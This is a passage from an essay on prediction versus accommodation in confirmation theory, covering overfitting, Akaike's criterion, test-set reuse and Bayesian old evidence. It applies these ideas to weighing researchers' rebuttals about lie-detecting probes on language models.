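where P(H | D) is how probable the hypothesis would be if the data were accurate. Suppose that a certain explanation would be 80 percent probable if the data were accurate and 30 percent probable if they weren't. A reader who is 98 percent sure of accommodated data should then give the explanation a probability of 79 percent. If the same explanation had predicted the data, and the reader was only 90 percent sure of them for that reason, the answer would be 75 percent.

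Prediction may have advantages of its own that outweigh those of accommodation, so Dellsén does not conclude that accommodation is better overall. If a successful prediction is also a sign that the author did not fudge, the explanation might be 85 percent probable given accurate data. Its total probability is then 79.5 percent, slightly higher than that of the accommodated version. Dellsén thinks that both advantages are normally present and that there is no obvious way to tell which is stronger. But the advantage of accommodation practically disappears if you gathered the data yourself, and it shrinks if others could easily check them.

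The argument also seems to cover fewer predictions than Dellsén's definition includes. Dellsén, too, classifies data by whether they were used to build the hypothesis, not by when they were obtained, so the shift in Mercury's orbit can count as predicted. But the astronomers who first measured it could not have distorted their figures to fit general relativity, because the theory did not exist yet. Only people who know the hypothesis and care about it while collecting the data have a motive to distort the data to suit it. So the argument counts against forecasters who test their own forecasts, and much less against results that somebody else had already obtained.

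### When the defender runs the follow-up

In the original story, the critics run Omar's test. He can't have fudged his explanation to fit a result that didn't exist yet, and the critics have no motive to distort the result in his favor, since if anything they would like him to fail. A score of 91 percent is then about as free of both kinds of distortion as this sort of evidence can be.

Defenders often run such experiments themselves. Whoever shortens the replies for Omar's test has to use judgment, because some claims run over two sentences and others make no sense without the sentence before. Suppose that Omar does the cutting and the probe scores 74 percent. He will probably look for mistakes in the cutting and find some. If it scores 91 percent, he will probably not look. Even if every correction he made were justified, the final figure would still be too high. His forecast protects the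 explanation from fudging, but it also gives him a reason to care how the data come out.

Ruth would still face this problem if she ran the follow-up without making a forecast. Dellsén's accommodator has no hypothesis to protect while gathering data and can adopt any that fits. But a defender of probes already holds the core claim, and her reputation and grant may depend on it. Ruth would therefore have a motive to skew the data toward anything that saves the core claim, and then a chance to distort her explanation to fit the data. She may also overstate her confidence in that explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a common suspicion that accommodators may be endorsing a theory because of social pressure, whatever its merits.

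To reassure readers, Omar can write down the rule for cutting replies before he starts and give the job to someone who doesn't know which replies the probe got wrong. He can also publish the shortened replies. Dellsén thinks that easily checked data are becoming rarer in science, but a few hundred texts and a small probe are easy to check if the model is public. A skeptic could go through Omar's cuts and rerun the probe on the shortened replies, which would remove most of the reason to trust his data less than an accommodator's.

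Quick experiments create a different problem, though. If a skeptic can run the test in an afternoon, Omar could have run it before he announced his forecast. He would then be in the position of the secretive scientist Douglas and Magnus describe, free to adjust both the explanation and the cutting until they agreed. A dated public forecast does not rule this out, because he already had access to the critics' long replies. Testing the forecast on replies that the critics have not yet released would rule it out.

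## Overfitting: the statistical argument of Hitchcock and Sober

Even an author who does no fudging can overfit an explanation by choosing whatever fits the data best at every step. Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, base their account of prediction on this risk. They suggest that accommodation is a defective method only when its users fail to guard against overfitting.

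### How a closer fit can predict worse

Suppose Ruth sorts the critics' long replies into forty batches by length and plots the probe's accuracy on each batch. Accuracy tends to fall as the replies get longer, but the points don't form a straight line, because some batches happen to contain easier lies than others. Statisticians call this accidental variation noise. Another forty batches would show the same downward trend with a different scatter.

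Ruth's rebuttal is that accuracy falls steadily with length. That describes a family of straight lines, and she needs the data to pick one. In statistics such a family is called a model, and the numbers that distinguish its members are its adjustable parameters. A straight line has two, its height and its slope. A colleague's rebuttal is that accuracy falls, recovers and falls again at particular lengths, which takes a curve with eight parameters. The curve will fit the forty points more closely, because its family includes every straight line. A curve with forty parameters could pass through every point, but it would also fit all the noise and would probably be badly wrong about the next batch.

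In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike worked out how much of a close fit to discount. His estimate of how well a model will predict new data is

estimated predictive accuracy = log P(data | L(M)) − k

where M is the model, L(M) is the member of it that fits the data best, and k is the number of adjustable parameters. The first term is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that this best member gives to the data. It is usually negative, and it gets closer to zero as the fit improves. The reason for subtracting k is that a fitted parameter always follows some of the noise. On average, this raises the log-likelihood of the old data half a unit above what the parameter's true value would give, and lowers that of equally many new data half a unit below it. The fit to the old data is therefore too flattering by about one unit per parameter.

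Say that Ruth's line has a log-likelihood of −100 and her colleague's curve −96, so the curve makes the observed accuracies about 55 times more probable. Akaike's criterion subtracts one for each parameter, which gives the line −100 − 2 = −102 and the curve −96 − 8 = −104. We should expect the curve to predict worse, because its six extra parameters improved the log-likelihood by only four. The criterion doesn't always favor the simpler model. A curve with five parameters that fitted as well as her colleague's would have scored −101 and beaten the line.

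### Penny Predictor and Annie Accommodator

Hitchcock and Sober imagine two scientists who work separately and end up with the same data. Penny Predictor builds her theory from part of the data and then predicts the rest very accurately. Annie Accommodator has all the data before she proposes a theory, and her theory fits them. They argue that whether we should expect Penny's theory to do better than Annie's on future data depends on what else we know.

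If Penny and Annie propose the same theory, it can't matter who predicted what, because one theory can't have two different degrees of accuracy. Omar and Lena also propose the same theory, so overfitting is no reason to give Omar extra credit.

If Penny and Annie instead propose different theories whose Akaike scores we can calculate, we should compare the scores and ignore who predicted and who accommodated. If Penny used the eight-parameter curve and Annie the straight line, Annie's −102 beats Penny's −104, even though Penny made a successful prediction.

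Prediction makes a difference when we can't see the theories, or don't know how their authors built them. Annie's close fit is then weak evidence for her theory, because she could have got it by overfitting. Penny could have overfitted the initial data too, but then she would probably have predicted the rest badly. Her success is evidence that she balanced fit against simplicity, and therefore that her theory has the higher score. Annie can remove the suspicion by showing that she used Akaike's criterion or some other safeguard. Her theory might even score higher than Penny's, because she based it on more data.

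Some accommodations hardly need a safeguard. In another of Hitchcock and Sober's examples, which Douglas and Magnus quote, Marsha holds a tape measure against her desk, reads off 150 centimeters, and concludes that the desk is between 149 and 151 centimeters wide. Her accommodation is harmless, like Mayo's class average, because there is little risk of overfitting with only one parameter and a decent tape measure.

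This is a weak and local predictivism. Hitchcock and Sober do not say how often each kind of case arises, which a reader of rebuttals would want to know. Machine learning papers seldom report the search that led to an explanation, so cases in which prediction helps are probably common.

The philosopher Lee objects to the inference from Penny's success to her way of working. The inference relies on two inequalities between likelihoods, each a claim that something is more probable on one supposition than on another. Lee argues that we have no good reason to believe the second inequality, and that the argument also has a surprising implication in favor of accommodation. Whether or not Lee is right, Penny's success can be weak evidence against overfitting, because it is informative only to the extent that an overfitted theory would have failed. If Ruth had four thousand batches instead of forty,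 a curve with six parameters too many would follow the noise so slightly that it would predict new batches almost as well as the line.

### What should we count?

Douglas and Magnus give several reasons why readers can't rely on Akaike's formula alone and ignore forecasts. The formula relies on assumptions that it can't be used to check. It also requires a principled way to sort hypotheses into families. Without one, Ruth's colleague could write seven of the eight numbers into the statement of the rebuttal and declare that the curve has only one adjustable parameter. Sometimes there are good independent reasons for fixing a number in advance, but no formal rule identifies them. Counting parameters may not even make sense for scientific theories. Newtonian mechanics in general has no definite number of parameters, although a Newtonian description of a particular system does. In all these cases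 a successful prediction can still provide some assurance.

The formula also doesn't work for neural networks. A linear probe on one layer of Llama 3.3 70B has about 8,000 parameters, one for each activation in the layer. Suppose Ruth trains such a probe on 1,000 statements, half of them lies, and it classifies every one correctly with near certainty. Its log-likelihood is then close to zero, the highest possible value, and its Akaike score is about −8,000. Giving each statement a 50 percent chance of being a lie uses no parameters and scores −693. Guessing therefore scores far better than the probe, even though probes of this size can do well on held-out data. Akaike derived the formula for cases with many more data points than parameters, so it doesn't apply here.

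Large networks depart even further from the classical picture. In 2021 Mikhail Belkin wrote that fitting noisy training data exactly need not lead to poor performance on new data. According to the abstract of a talk, *What is overfitting?*, this is puzzling only in one sense of "overfitting". If the word means that a simpler model would have done better on new data, the success of huge networks is surprising. But it can also mean just that a model does much worse on new data than on its training data. That can happen to a network of any size, and one can check for it by testing the network on held-out data, without counting anything.

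Counting a probe's weights would leave out most of what a defender can adjust. The defender also chooses the layer, the threshold above which an answer counts as a lie, the data sets and the metric. With 80 layers, five thresholds, three data sets and four metrics to choose from, a defender could produce 4,800 versions of a rebuttal. If the method is supposed to find many concepts inside a model, the defender also chooses which concepts to test. Such tuning comes up again in the dispute over sparse autoencoders.

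### How a benchmark gets used up

A defender who simply tries many versions and reports the best can gain only a limited amount from luck. The defender in the earlier example tested eighty layers on the critics' long replies and got 88 percent at layer 31. If the critics had 100 replies, half of them lies, and no layer carried any signal, each layer would score about 50 percent, give or take five points. The best of the eighty would score about 62 by luck, and the best of 4,800 such attempts would reach only about 68. A score of 88 is therefore almost certainly not this kind of luck, although layer 31 will probably do slightly worse on new replies. With only 20 replies, the best of eighty useless layers would score about 76, and 88 would be much less impressive.

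Luck raises scores faster when people use earlier scores to decide what to try next. Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions and a secret answer key, and somebody submits 1,000 lists of random answers and learns each list's score. The best list will get about 55 percent. But if they take the 500 or so lists that scored above half, and answer each question as the majority of those lists did, the combined list will get about 71 percent on this test and 50 percent on any other. Each of those lists has slightly more right answers than wrong ones, and the vote adds up these small surpluses to recover much of the answer key.

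Defenders don't do this deliberately, but a team that keeps each change that raises its score and discards each change that lowers it is doing something similar. The team learns a little about the test from every score and builds that information into the method, so a high score may be weak evidence of how the method performs on other data. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) makes the general point that, when choices depend on earlier results, a researcher can in principle overfit a test set substantially with relatively few evaluations on it.

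### What happened when researchers checked

Image recognition was a good test of this worry because by 2019 researchers had competed on the same few image collections for about a decade. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two of these collections, following the original procedures as closely as they could. The classifiers' accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

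The better models lost less accuracy than the worse ones, which is evidence against a decade of overfitting. Better models mostly came later, which gave them more chance to adapt to the old tests, so overfitting should have made them lose the most. Each extra point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test went with about 1.7 extra points on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest of their candidate images for ImageNet, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original test.

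In that study the new images might have differed from the old ones. A later study avoided this problem by using data from a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, whose organizers had fresh test data of exactly the same kind. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), this later study also found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

Researchers have suggested several reasons why reusing test sets did so little harm. Mania, Miller and colleagues argued in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) that competing models make very similar predictions, so hundreds of entries amount to far fewer separate attempts. Neighboring layers of a language model contain similar information, which probably offers some of the same protection. Another suggestion is that having many possible answers helps. ImageNet models choose among a thousand categories, but a lie detector chooses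 between two, so work on lie detection lacks this safeguard.

In the most direct measurement, *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. Each time, they tried thirty combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and compared the one that did best on the test data with the one that did best on separate validation data, which is the approved way to choose. Choosing by the test data raised average reported accuracy by only 0.08 to 0.18 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but by up to 1.56 points on MNIST-1D, a small artificial benchmark, and up to 1.58 on MRPC, where models decide whether two sentences mean the same. On CIFAR-10, nearly half the gains were exactly zero, almost always because both methods picked the same settings.

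The rankings barely changed when Fregonara and colleagues tuned every model on the test data, and the best model always stayed on top. They conclude that researchers may tune this way as long as they report it. For rebuttals, though, it matters a lot that every model was tuned this way. On MRPC, RoBERTa scored 85.96 percent with approved tuning, just behind DeBERTa's 86.23, but 87.13 when tuned on the test data. Someone who gave only RoBERTa this advantage would report the wrong winner. These differences are smaller than the usual variation between runs, but alignment papers often argue over margins like these. A defender who retunes the losing method on the critics' benchmark but copies the baseline's score from the critics' paper makes the same unequal comparison.

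There are other reasons not to apply the reassuring figures directly to rebuttals. Fregonara and colleagues chose the thirty combinations at random, without using one result to decide what to try next. They acknowledge that tuning by hand could lead to more overfitting, and that they measured a single search, not years of reuse by many groups. Defenders tune by hand, often on a few hundred examples, after reading the failures one by one.

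Since the studies of 2019, benchmarks have also begun to lose their value because their questions end up in the data that companies use to train language models. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports that a public collection of training text contained material from 27.7 percent of the entries in MMLU, a widely used exam for language models. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) covers 20 benchmarks and finds that some base models, the versions before any further training, can reproduce whole test questions with their answers. When such examples earn no credit, some models' scores fall substantially and the ranking changes. A defender may have had no part in this leakage, which is different from tuning, but it gives critics another reason to keep some of their test data private.

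### New data of the same kind

Held-out data protect against overfitting, but success on them may be less of a prediction than it appears. In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) trained a small neural network on microscope images from one Dutch hospital to recognize breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. The network scored 0.98 on unseen slides from the same hospital, on the scale von Klinski and colleagues used for lie detectors, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.94 on 34,904 images from another Dutch hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently.

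Pizzochero and Ratti argue that the network's correct answers on unseen images from the first hospital are pure accommodation, at least in the ideal case where those images come from exactly the same process as the training images. Training selects a network for the patterns it picks up rather than for its answers to individual images. Unseen images from the first hospital contain the same signs of cancer and the same peculiarities of staining as the training images, so training has already selected the network for every pattern in them. The other hospital's images share only the signs of cancer, so correct answers there are partly accommodation and partly prediction. A correct answer would be a pure prediction only if the image had no pattern in common with the training data, and then the network would be right only by luck.

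On this view even Penny might not count as a predictor, because the data she predicts are the rest of the set she started with. That seems too strict. A network that had merely memorized its training images would have failed on the unseen slides, so the 0.98 rules that out. The network could still depend on one hospital's stain, though, and Akaike's score wouldn't reveal this either, because it estimates accuracy on new data from the same source.

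Pizzochero and Ratti also measured how far each of the second hospital's images lay from its ten nearest training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. The median distance was 0.11 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. So the network was most likely to fail on images far from its training images, where success would have been most like a prediction. But the measure is imperfect, because unseen images from the first hospital were about as far from the training images as those from the second, and a distance computed from the network's internal representation can't reflect differences that the representation leaves out.

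The same distinction applies to a defender who uses half of the critics' replies to choose a layer and the other half to test it. A good score on the second half shows that the layer didn't just happen to suit the particular replies used to choose it. But if the company opens every honest reply with a greeting and every evasive one with an apology, a probe that detects apologies will score well on both halves. Replies from another company would be a better test.

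The shortened replies in Omar's forecast resemble the single sentences on which his team trained the probe, so Pizzochero and Ratti could say that the probe's 91 percent is largely accommodation. But Omar reached his explanation without any shortened replies, so for the explanation the 91 percent is still a prediction.

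## The Bayesian case that order adds nothing

Bayesians treat probabilities as degrees of confidence and revise them using Bayes' theorem. The theorem has terms for how plausible a hypothesis was before the evidence came in and how well it fits the evidence, but none for when someone thought of it. Some Bayesians conclude from this that Omar deserves no more credit than Lena.

The theorem is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a hypothesis are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. This is the version in Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017), leaving out the background information:

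odds on H after E = odds on H before E × P(E | H) / P(E | not H)

where H is the hypothesis, E is the evidence, and the last fraction is the likelihood ratio.

Suppose a reader gives Omar's length explanation odds of 0.25 before seeing any results. She thinks the near-chance score on long replies is twice as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. Once she has seen that score, she thinks the 91 percent on shortened replies is five times as likely if he is right. Her odds become 0.25 × 2 × 5 = 2.5, or a probability of about 71 percent.

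If she had seen the 91 percent first, the ratios might have been 2.5 and then 4, because a good score on short texts is weaker evidence to someone who hasn't yet seen the probe fail on long ones. But their product still has to be 10, because in either order she compares the probability of getting both results if the explanation is right with the probability of getting both if it is wrong.

Predictivists care about a different order, whether the hypothesis came before the result. Johann Balmer constructed a formula from the measured wavelengths of some of the light that hydrogen gives off, and the formula also gave wavelengths he did not know about. As Howson (1989) recounts in *Accommodation, Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, the philosopher Carl Hempel asked whether these wavelengths would have confirmed the formula as strongly if they had been among Balmer's data. By the theorem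 they would have, as long as the formula was equally plausible to begin with.

### Keynes's diagnosis

John Maynard Keynes's explanation of why forecasts impress people depends on that condition. The "peculiar virtue of prediction or predesignation is altogether imaginary", he wrote in 1921 (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Predesignation means stating a hypothesis before examining the cases that will test it. Someone who proposes a hypothesis in advance usually has a reason for it. If the data then agree, the hypothesis has both that reason and the data in its favor, while a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data. People see that the first is better supported and wrongly credit the timing. Keynes thought that if the forecaster was merely guessing, having guessed before seeing the data adds no support.

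Keynes applied this to an example from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who had looked up the first five poets in a biographical dictionary. They died aged 48, 76, 84, 48 and 45. For each age, the difference between the two digits leaves a remainder of one when divided by three. Roughly a third of two-digit numbers have this property, so five in a row would happen by chance less than once in a hundred times. Nobody believes that this pattern governs the lives of poets. Peirce's lesson was that cases can't prove a generalization that they themselves suggested. Keynes replied that the generalization is weak because it has no connection with anything else we know and rests on only five instances. It would be just as silly if somebody had guessed it before opening the dictionary.

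Keynes also considered the *Nautical Almanac*, which prints the positions of the sun, moon and planets in advance. People sometimes said its daily success was the best proof of the laws of dynamics. He agreed the evidence was strong, but attributed its strength to the variety of the cases and the single principle behind the calculations.

Keynes dismissed the worry that people with a theory will "cook" the statistics, except where the investigator's impartiality is in doubt. The impartiality of someone defending an alignment method is nearly always in doubt, so the exception covers most rebuttals readers will see.

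### Why a fitted hypothesis starts lower

Howson turned Keynes's remark into a proof. One of his illustrations, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, is again Mercury's orbit. General relativity implies the observed orbit without any adjustment. Newton's theory can also yield it if the sun is slightly flattened, but physicists have to work out the amount of flattening from the orbit itself.

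Let K be the core, Newton's theory with a flattened sun, and let K* be the version with the fitted amount. K* contains everything in K and adds a number, so it can't be more probable than K. We can also calculate how much less probable it is. Given K, the observed orbit e occurs only if the flattening has exactly the fitted amount, so K* is equivalent to K and e together. If K alone makes e neither more nor less probable, then

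P(K*) = P(K) × P(e)

Because K* implies e, observing e divides its probability by P(e):

P(K* | e) = P(K*) / P(e) = P(K)

The fitted version, K*, ends up as probable as the core, K, was at the start. A rival R that implied e all along rises from P(R) to P(R) / P(e). Suppose K and R each start at 5 percent and e has a probability of 10 percent. Then K* rises from 0.5 percent to 5 percent, and R rises from 5 percent to 50 percent. Both become ten times more probable, and R ends up more probable than K* only because it started that way.

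This tenfold lead is the bonus of 1/P(e) that Howson (2007), *Reply to Hudson*, gives the predicting theory when it and the core start out equally probable. Howson is a critic of predictivism, yet he writes that "there is a virtue in prediction per se". He means the virtue of having nothing to adjust, which a theory has no matter who proposes it or when. A low enough starting probability can outweigh the bonus. If R had started at 0.1 percent, it would have reached only 1 percent, and the accommodating theory would still be more probable.

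In the same example, the probability of the core K stays at 5 percent throughout. This is a numerical illustration of Worrall's view that fitted data support the specific version of a theory without supporting its core. In 1978, Worrall had made the stricter claim that the consequences used in building a theory don't support it at all. Howson used the result against that earlier claim, because those consequences do support K*, even though they don't support K.

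The cost of flexibility also appears when we judge a core claim as a whole. To find how probable it makes the data, we average over the settings that it leaves open, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand:

P(E | core) = sum over all settings s of P(s | core) × P(E | core, s)

Suppose Ruth claims that the probe stops working above some number of words, and she considers ten cutoffs from 20 to 200 words equally plausible. A colleague claims, from the way the probe was designed, that the cutoff is 40. The critics' data then show accuracy collapsing at about 40 words. Such data are 90 percent probable if the cutoff is 40 and practically impossible if it is any of the other nine. The colleague's claim gives the data a probability of 0.9, while Ruth's gives them 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The data favor the colleague's claim over Ruth's by ten to one, even though Ruth's claim fits them just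 as well once her cutoff is set at 40.

Ruth can't escape the penalty by announcing afterward that the cutoff is 40, because that version had only a tenth of the prior probability of her general claim, which exactly cancels its tenfold better fit. This avoids a problem with Akaike's criterion, under which an author can hide parameters by writing their values into the hypothesis. Unlike Akaike's penalty, this one also depends on how finely a setting must be tuned. It is tiny for a setting that hardly affects the fit and can be large for one that needs very fine tuning.

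All of this depends on giving each version the probability it deserved before the data came in. Howson argues that we need this prior probability however large the likelihood ratio is. For example, after counting the heads in 100 tosses of a coin, we could form the hypothesis that the coin came up heads exactly that many times and that most of the moon is made of green cheese. This fits the data perfectly, whereas the hypothesis that the tosses were ordinary and independent gives any exact count a small probability. We can reject the green cheese hypothesis only because its prior probability is so low.

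It is harder to say where the prior should come from. Howson suggests looking at simplicity, unity and the judgment of experts, and accepts that this often won't yield an exact number. On the forum LessWrong, the article *problem of old evidence* describes how a theory's length could set the prior instead. If an invented Dr. Bad tailors a theory of gravity to Mercury's orbit, the tailoring makes the theory longer, whereas Einstein's theory is too compact to hide information about Mercury. Length works well for equations but helps less with Ruth's cutoff, because "40 words" takes no longer to write than "80 words", and a reader who has seen the data may sincerely feel that 40 was always the natural choice.

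### Ten culprits

The lie-detecting probe lets us compare a forecast with a search. Let C be the core claim behind such probes, that there is an internal signal of truth to find. Before the critics' test, a reader gives C a probability of 0.3. She thinks the probe will fail with probability 0.2 if C is true, since something else might go wrong, and 0.9 if C is false. When the probe fails, her odds on C drop from 0.43 to 0.43 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.095, or a probability of 0.087.

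If C is true, the failure has one of ten causes, such as averaging over every word or the choice of layer, and the reader has no idea which. Correcting the actual cause gives the probe a 0.9 probability of success on a retest. Any other correction gives it a probability of 0.02, as does every correction if C is false.

One defender picks a culprit at random, announces it, corrects it and succeeds. If C is true, the chance of this is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.108. Another quietly tries all ten corrections and finds at least one that works. The chance of this is 1 − 0.1 × 0.98⁹ = 0.917 if C is true and 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 0.183 if it is false. Omar names the averaging because he has seen it ruin other classifiers on long texts, such as those that judge whether a product review is favorable. Suppose this makes averaging 70 percent likely to be the culprit if C is true, but doesn't change the probability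 of C. His chance of success if C is true is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.636.

| What the defender did | Chance of success if C is true | Chance of success if C is false | Probability of C after success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessed one culprit blindly | 0.108 | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Tried all ten, with at least one success | 0.917 | 0.183 | 0.32 |
| Named one culprit on good grounds | 0.636 | 0.02 | 0.75 |

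The blind guesser made a risky public forecast that came true, but did hardly better than the defender who tried everything. Trying all ten raises the chance of success about ninefold if C is false and almost as much if C is true, so the likelihood ratio barely changes. Omar did much better because of his grounds.

It doesn't matter when the evidence arrives, either. Suppose the blind guesser happened to draw the averaging, succeeded, and only then read about the other classifiers. Evidence that raises the probability of one of ten culprits from 10 to 70 percent must be 21 times as probable if that culprit is to blame as if another is. Applying this factor after the success raises C from 0.34 to 0.75, the figure Omar reached. Lena could do the same, since she needs only the evidence Omar had.

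Hiding a search does harm because readers assume the defender had a reason to single out the reported correction, when there was none. Say the defender tried all ten corrections but reports only the one that worked, and writes as though averaging had been the obvious suspect. Readers will then put C at about 0.75 when it should be 0.32. With the full log, they could refine the estimate slightly, because C should be 0.30 if exactly one of the ten corrections worked.

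Searching openly, on the other hand, is a good way to test the core claim. If none of the ten corrections works, C falls below 0.01. If a single blind guess fails, C falls only from 0.087 to 0.080, because the guess would probably have failed even if the core claim were true. A critic should therefore want a defender to try all ten corrections, provided that the defender also publishes the failures.

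These figures depend heavily on how often a wrong correction succeeds. If that happened 20 percent of the time instead of 2, C would reach only 0.25 after Omar's success, 0.11 after the blind guess and 0.10 after the search. Some fields have searched in worse conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study that compared many features of infants' upbringing, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. The study found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to appear by chance. Howson gives the extreme case of a large enough collection of computers, each printing a different sequence of heads and tails. One of them is certain to match the next 99 tosses of a coin, but that match is no reason to bet on its prediction for the hundredth.

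### The problem of old evidence

In 1980 Clark Glymour raised a well-known difficulty that seems to turn Bayes' theorem against people who use it to deny that order matters. Someone who already knows a result gives it a probability of 1 whether the hypothesis is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't move. Mercury's orbit, which was already known, would then have given general relativity no support, and order would matter even more than predictivists think.

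Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, follows the philosopher Ellery Eells in separating two puzzles. The static puzzle is why Mercury's orbit still counts as evidence for relativity today, when everyone has already taken it into account. The dynamic puzzle is what raised Einstein's confidence in 1915, when he had observed nothing new. His confidence did rise, since he wrote that he had heart palpitations when he found that his theory gave the right orbit.

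Howson first answered the static puzzle by asking how much the result would change our odds if we knew everything we know now except the result. This is easy with a coin, because we can set aside the tosses and still say how probable each hypothesis makes them. It is harder with Mercury, because physicists' knowledge of the orbit had affected many of their other beliefs, and it isn't clear which of those to remove along with it. Sprenger adds that we can't always go back to just before people learned the result, since their confidence in it may have grown gradually. Without the result, the theory also might never have been formulated.

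In 1983, Daniel Garber, Richard Jeffrey and Ilkka Niiniluoto each published a different kind of answer, aimed at the dynamic puzzle. On their view, Einstein learned in 1915 that his theory implied the orbit. Bayesians usually assume that a rational person knows every logical consequence of every hypothesis, so all three had to relax that assumption. Garber proved that learning such a consequence can raise a person's confidence in a theory, but he did not show when it should. Jeffrey gave conditions under which it does. Sprenger objects that these conditions can exclude any theory that was already more than 50 percent probable, for instance when the person thought the theory equally likely to imply the result and its opposite. Sprenger's own solution combines these approaches with weaker assumptions.

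Howson (2017) rejects the whole approach because it treats a logical fact, that the theory implies the result, as the evidence. Physicists thought that Mercury's motion itself supported relativity, and discovering that the theory implied this motion only let them see the support. Howson instead treats the probability of a result given a hypothesis as a relation between the two that, like logical implication, doesn't depend on what anybody knows. Astronomers had measured the unexplained part of the shift in Mercury's perihelion at 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. Einstein's theory gave 43, and Newton's made a figure like that extremely improbable. The likelihood ratio is therefore enormous, and relativity ends up probable unless its prior was tiny. Mortera and Thompson (2025), in *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations*, also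 call it "simply incorrect" that Bayesian analysis gives old evidence no weight.

Howson's reply seems right about support, but it leaves part of the dynamic puzzle unsolved, because people, including readers of rebuttals, do change their minds when they notice a consequence. When Ruth explains a failure that everyone knows about, she adds no new result, and the reader's 0.2 for the chance of failure if C is true already allowed for something going wrong. If the reader had already counted dilution by harmless words among the possible causes, the probability of C should stay at 0.087.

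But the reader may never have thought of dilution. Suppose Ruth convinces her that a probe of this kind would fail on long replies half the time even if C is true. Then the 0.2 should have been 0.5. Redoing the calculation from the start gives C a probability of 0.19, more than twice what it was, without a forecast or a new experiment. An accommodating rebuttal can legitimately win back credit for the core claim in this way. The danger is that the reader already knows the result when she estimates what she should have expected, and a persuasive defender can push that estimate up. She should also ask whether dilution would make failure more likely if C is false, although that probability is already 0.9 and can't rise much.

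### What the denial leaves standing

Keynes and Howson argued against what is now called strong predictivism. The arguments that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites came before philosophers had distinguished strong from weak predictivism, so it is unclear what either would have said about the weak kind. But Keynes's diagnosis comes close to stating weak predictivism. If people who propose a hypothesis in advance usually have grounds for it, then a forecast is evidence that they have grounds, and a reader who can't see those grounds should give the forecast some weight.

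Later critics have mostly accepted this. Collins, who argued in 1994 against the value of prediction, granted that when we learn a theory predicted its data, we can learn something about the theory that gives us another reason to believe it. Harker wrote in 2008 that it was time to leave predictivism behind, but conceded that some weak versions may be correct. He worried that the label might lead people to rank predictive success above other signs of a good theory, such as endorsement by reliable scientists.

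A Bayesian can take account of timing without changing the theorem by treating what the author knew as part of the evidence. Mortera and Thompson do this for an invented murder trial based on a real case in California. The defendant, who ran from the scene with the victim's blood on his clothes, says that he merely witnessed the killing and that the killer was "a huge Samoan guy". Mortera and Thompson assume that Samoans make up about 1 percent of the local population. A DNA expert reports that blood found at the scene came from an unknown person whose DNA profile is much more common among Samoans than in most other groups.

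Mortera and Thompson assume that a defendant who had already heard about the report would certainly name a Samoan, whether he was guilty and inventing a story or had really seen a Samoan killer. His statement then doesn't help distinguish the two. If he hadn't heard about the report, they give a guilty defendant only a 5 percent chance of naming a Samoan, while one who had seen a Samoan killer would still be certain to do so. His statement is then 20 times as probable if he is telling the truth as it is if he is lying. The two cases differ in whether he could have used the report to make up his story, and the date matters only as evidence of that.

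Likewise, the theorem allows readers to treat Omar and Lena differently when they know only that he forecast the 91 percent and she didn't. If he publishes what he knew about other classifiers, readers can assess it directly, and Lena can appeal to it too. But researchers often can't put all their reasons into words. Omar may have read hundreds of the probe's failures and formed a sense of what was wrong that he couldn't defend in a paper. His forecast is then the only evidence readers have of those reasons.

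## What a successful forecast says about the forecaster

Philosophers who give forecasts extra weight can use Bayes' theorem too. They treat a forecast's success as evidence about the forecaster and work out what that implies for the hypothesis.

### A caller who is right 99 times

Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, compares two people who each list the results of 100 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin. The first watches 99 tosses, which seem random, then reports those results and adds that the next toss will be heads. The second writes down all 100 results before the first toss. The first 99 tosses match this list, and its last entry is heads. People Maher talked to thought heads was about 50% likely on the last toss in the first case and almost certain in the second.

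Both people have asserted the same 100 results, and the same 99 tosses agree with them. But anyone can read out a list, so the first person's 99 correct answers are no sign of a talent for calling coins. The second person either made 99 lucky guesses or has some method that works. Such a method is very unlikely, but the lucky guesses are far less likely still. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts the comparison like this:

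P(R) ≫ (1/2)⁹⁹ × (1 − P(R))

where R is the claim that the person has a reliable method, and ≫ means "is much greater than". Suppose that a reader gives R a probability of only one in a trillion before the tosses. After 99 correct calls, the odds on R are more than 600 quadrillion to one. Shorter runs can be persuasive too. Twenty correct calls bring someone who started at one in a million to about 50 percent.

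Maher proves that, under certain assumptions, the method that produced a hypothesis is more likely to be reliable if the hypothesis successfully predicted the evidence than if it was made to accommodate it, and that the hypothesis is therefore more probable too. The proof treats every method as either perfect or random, but Maher later extended it to methods in between.

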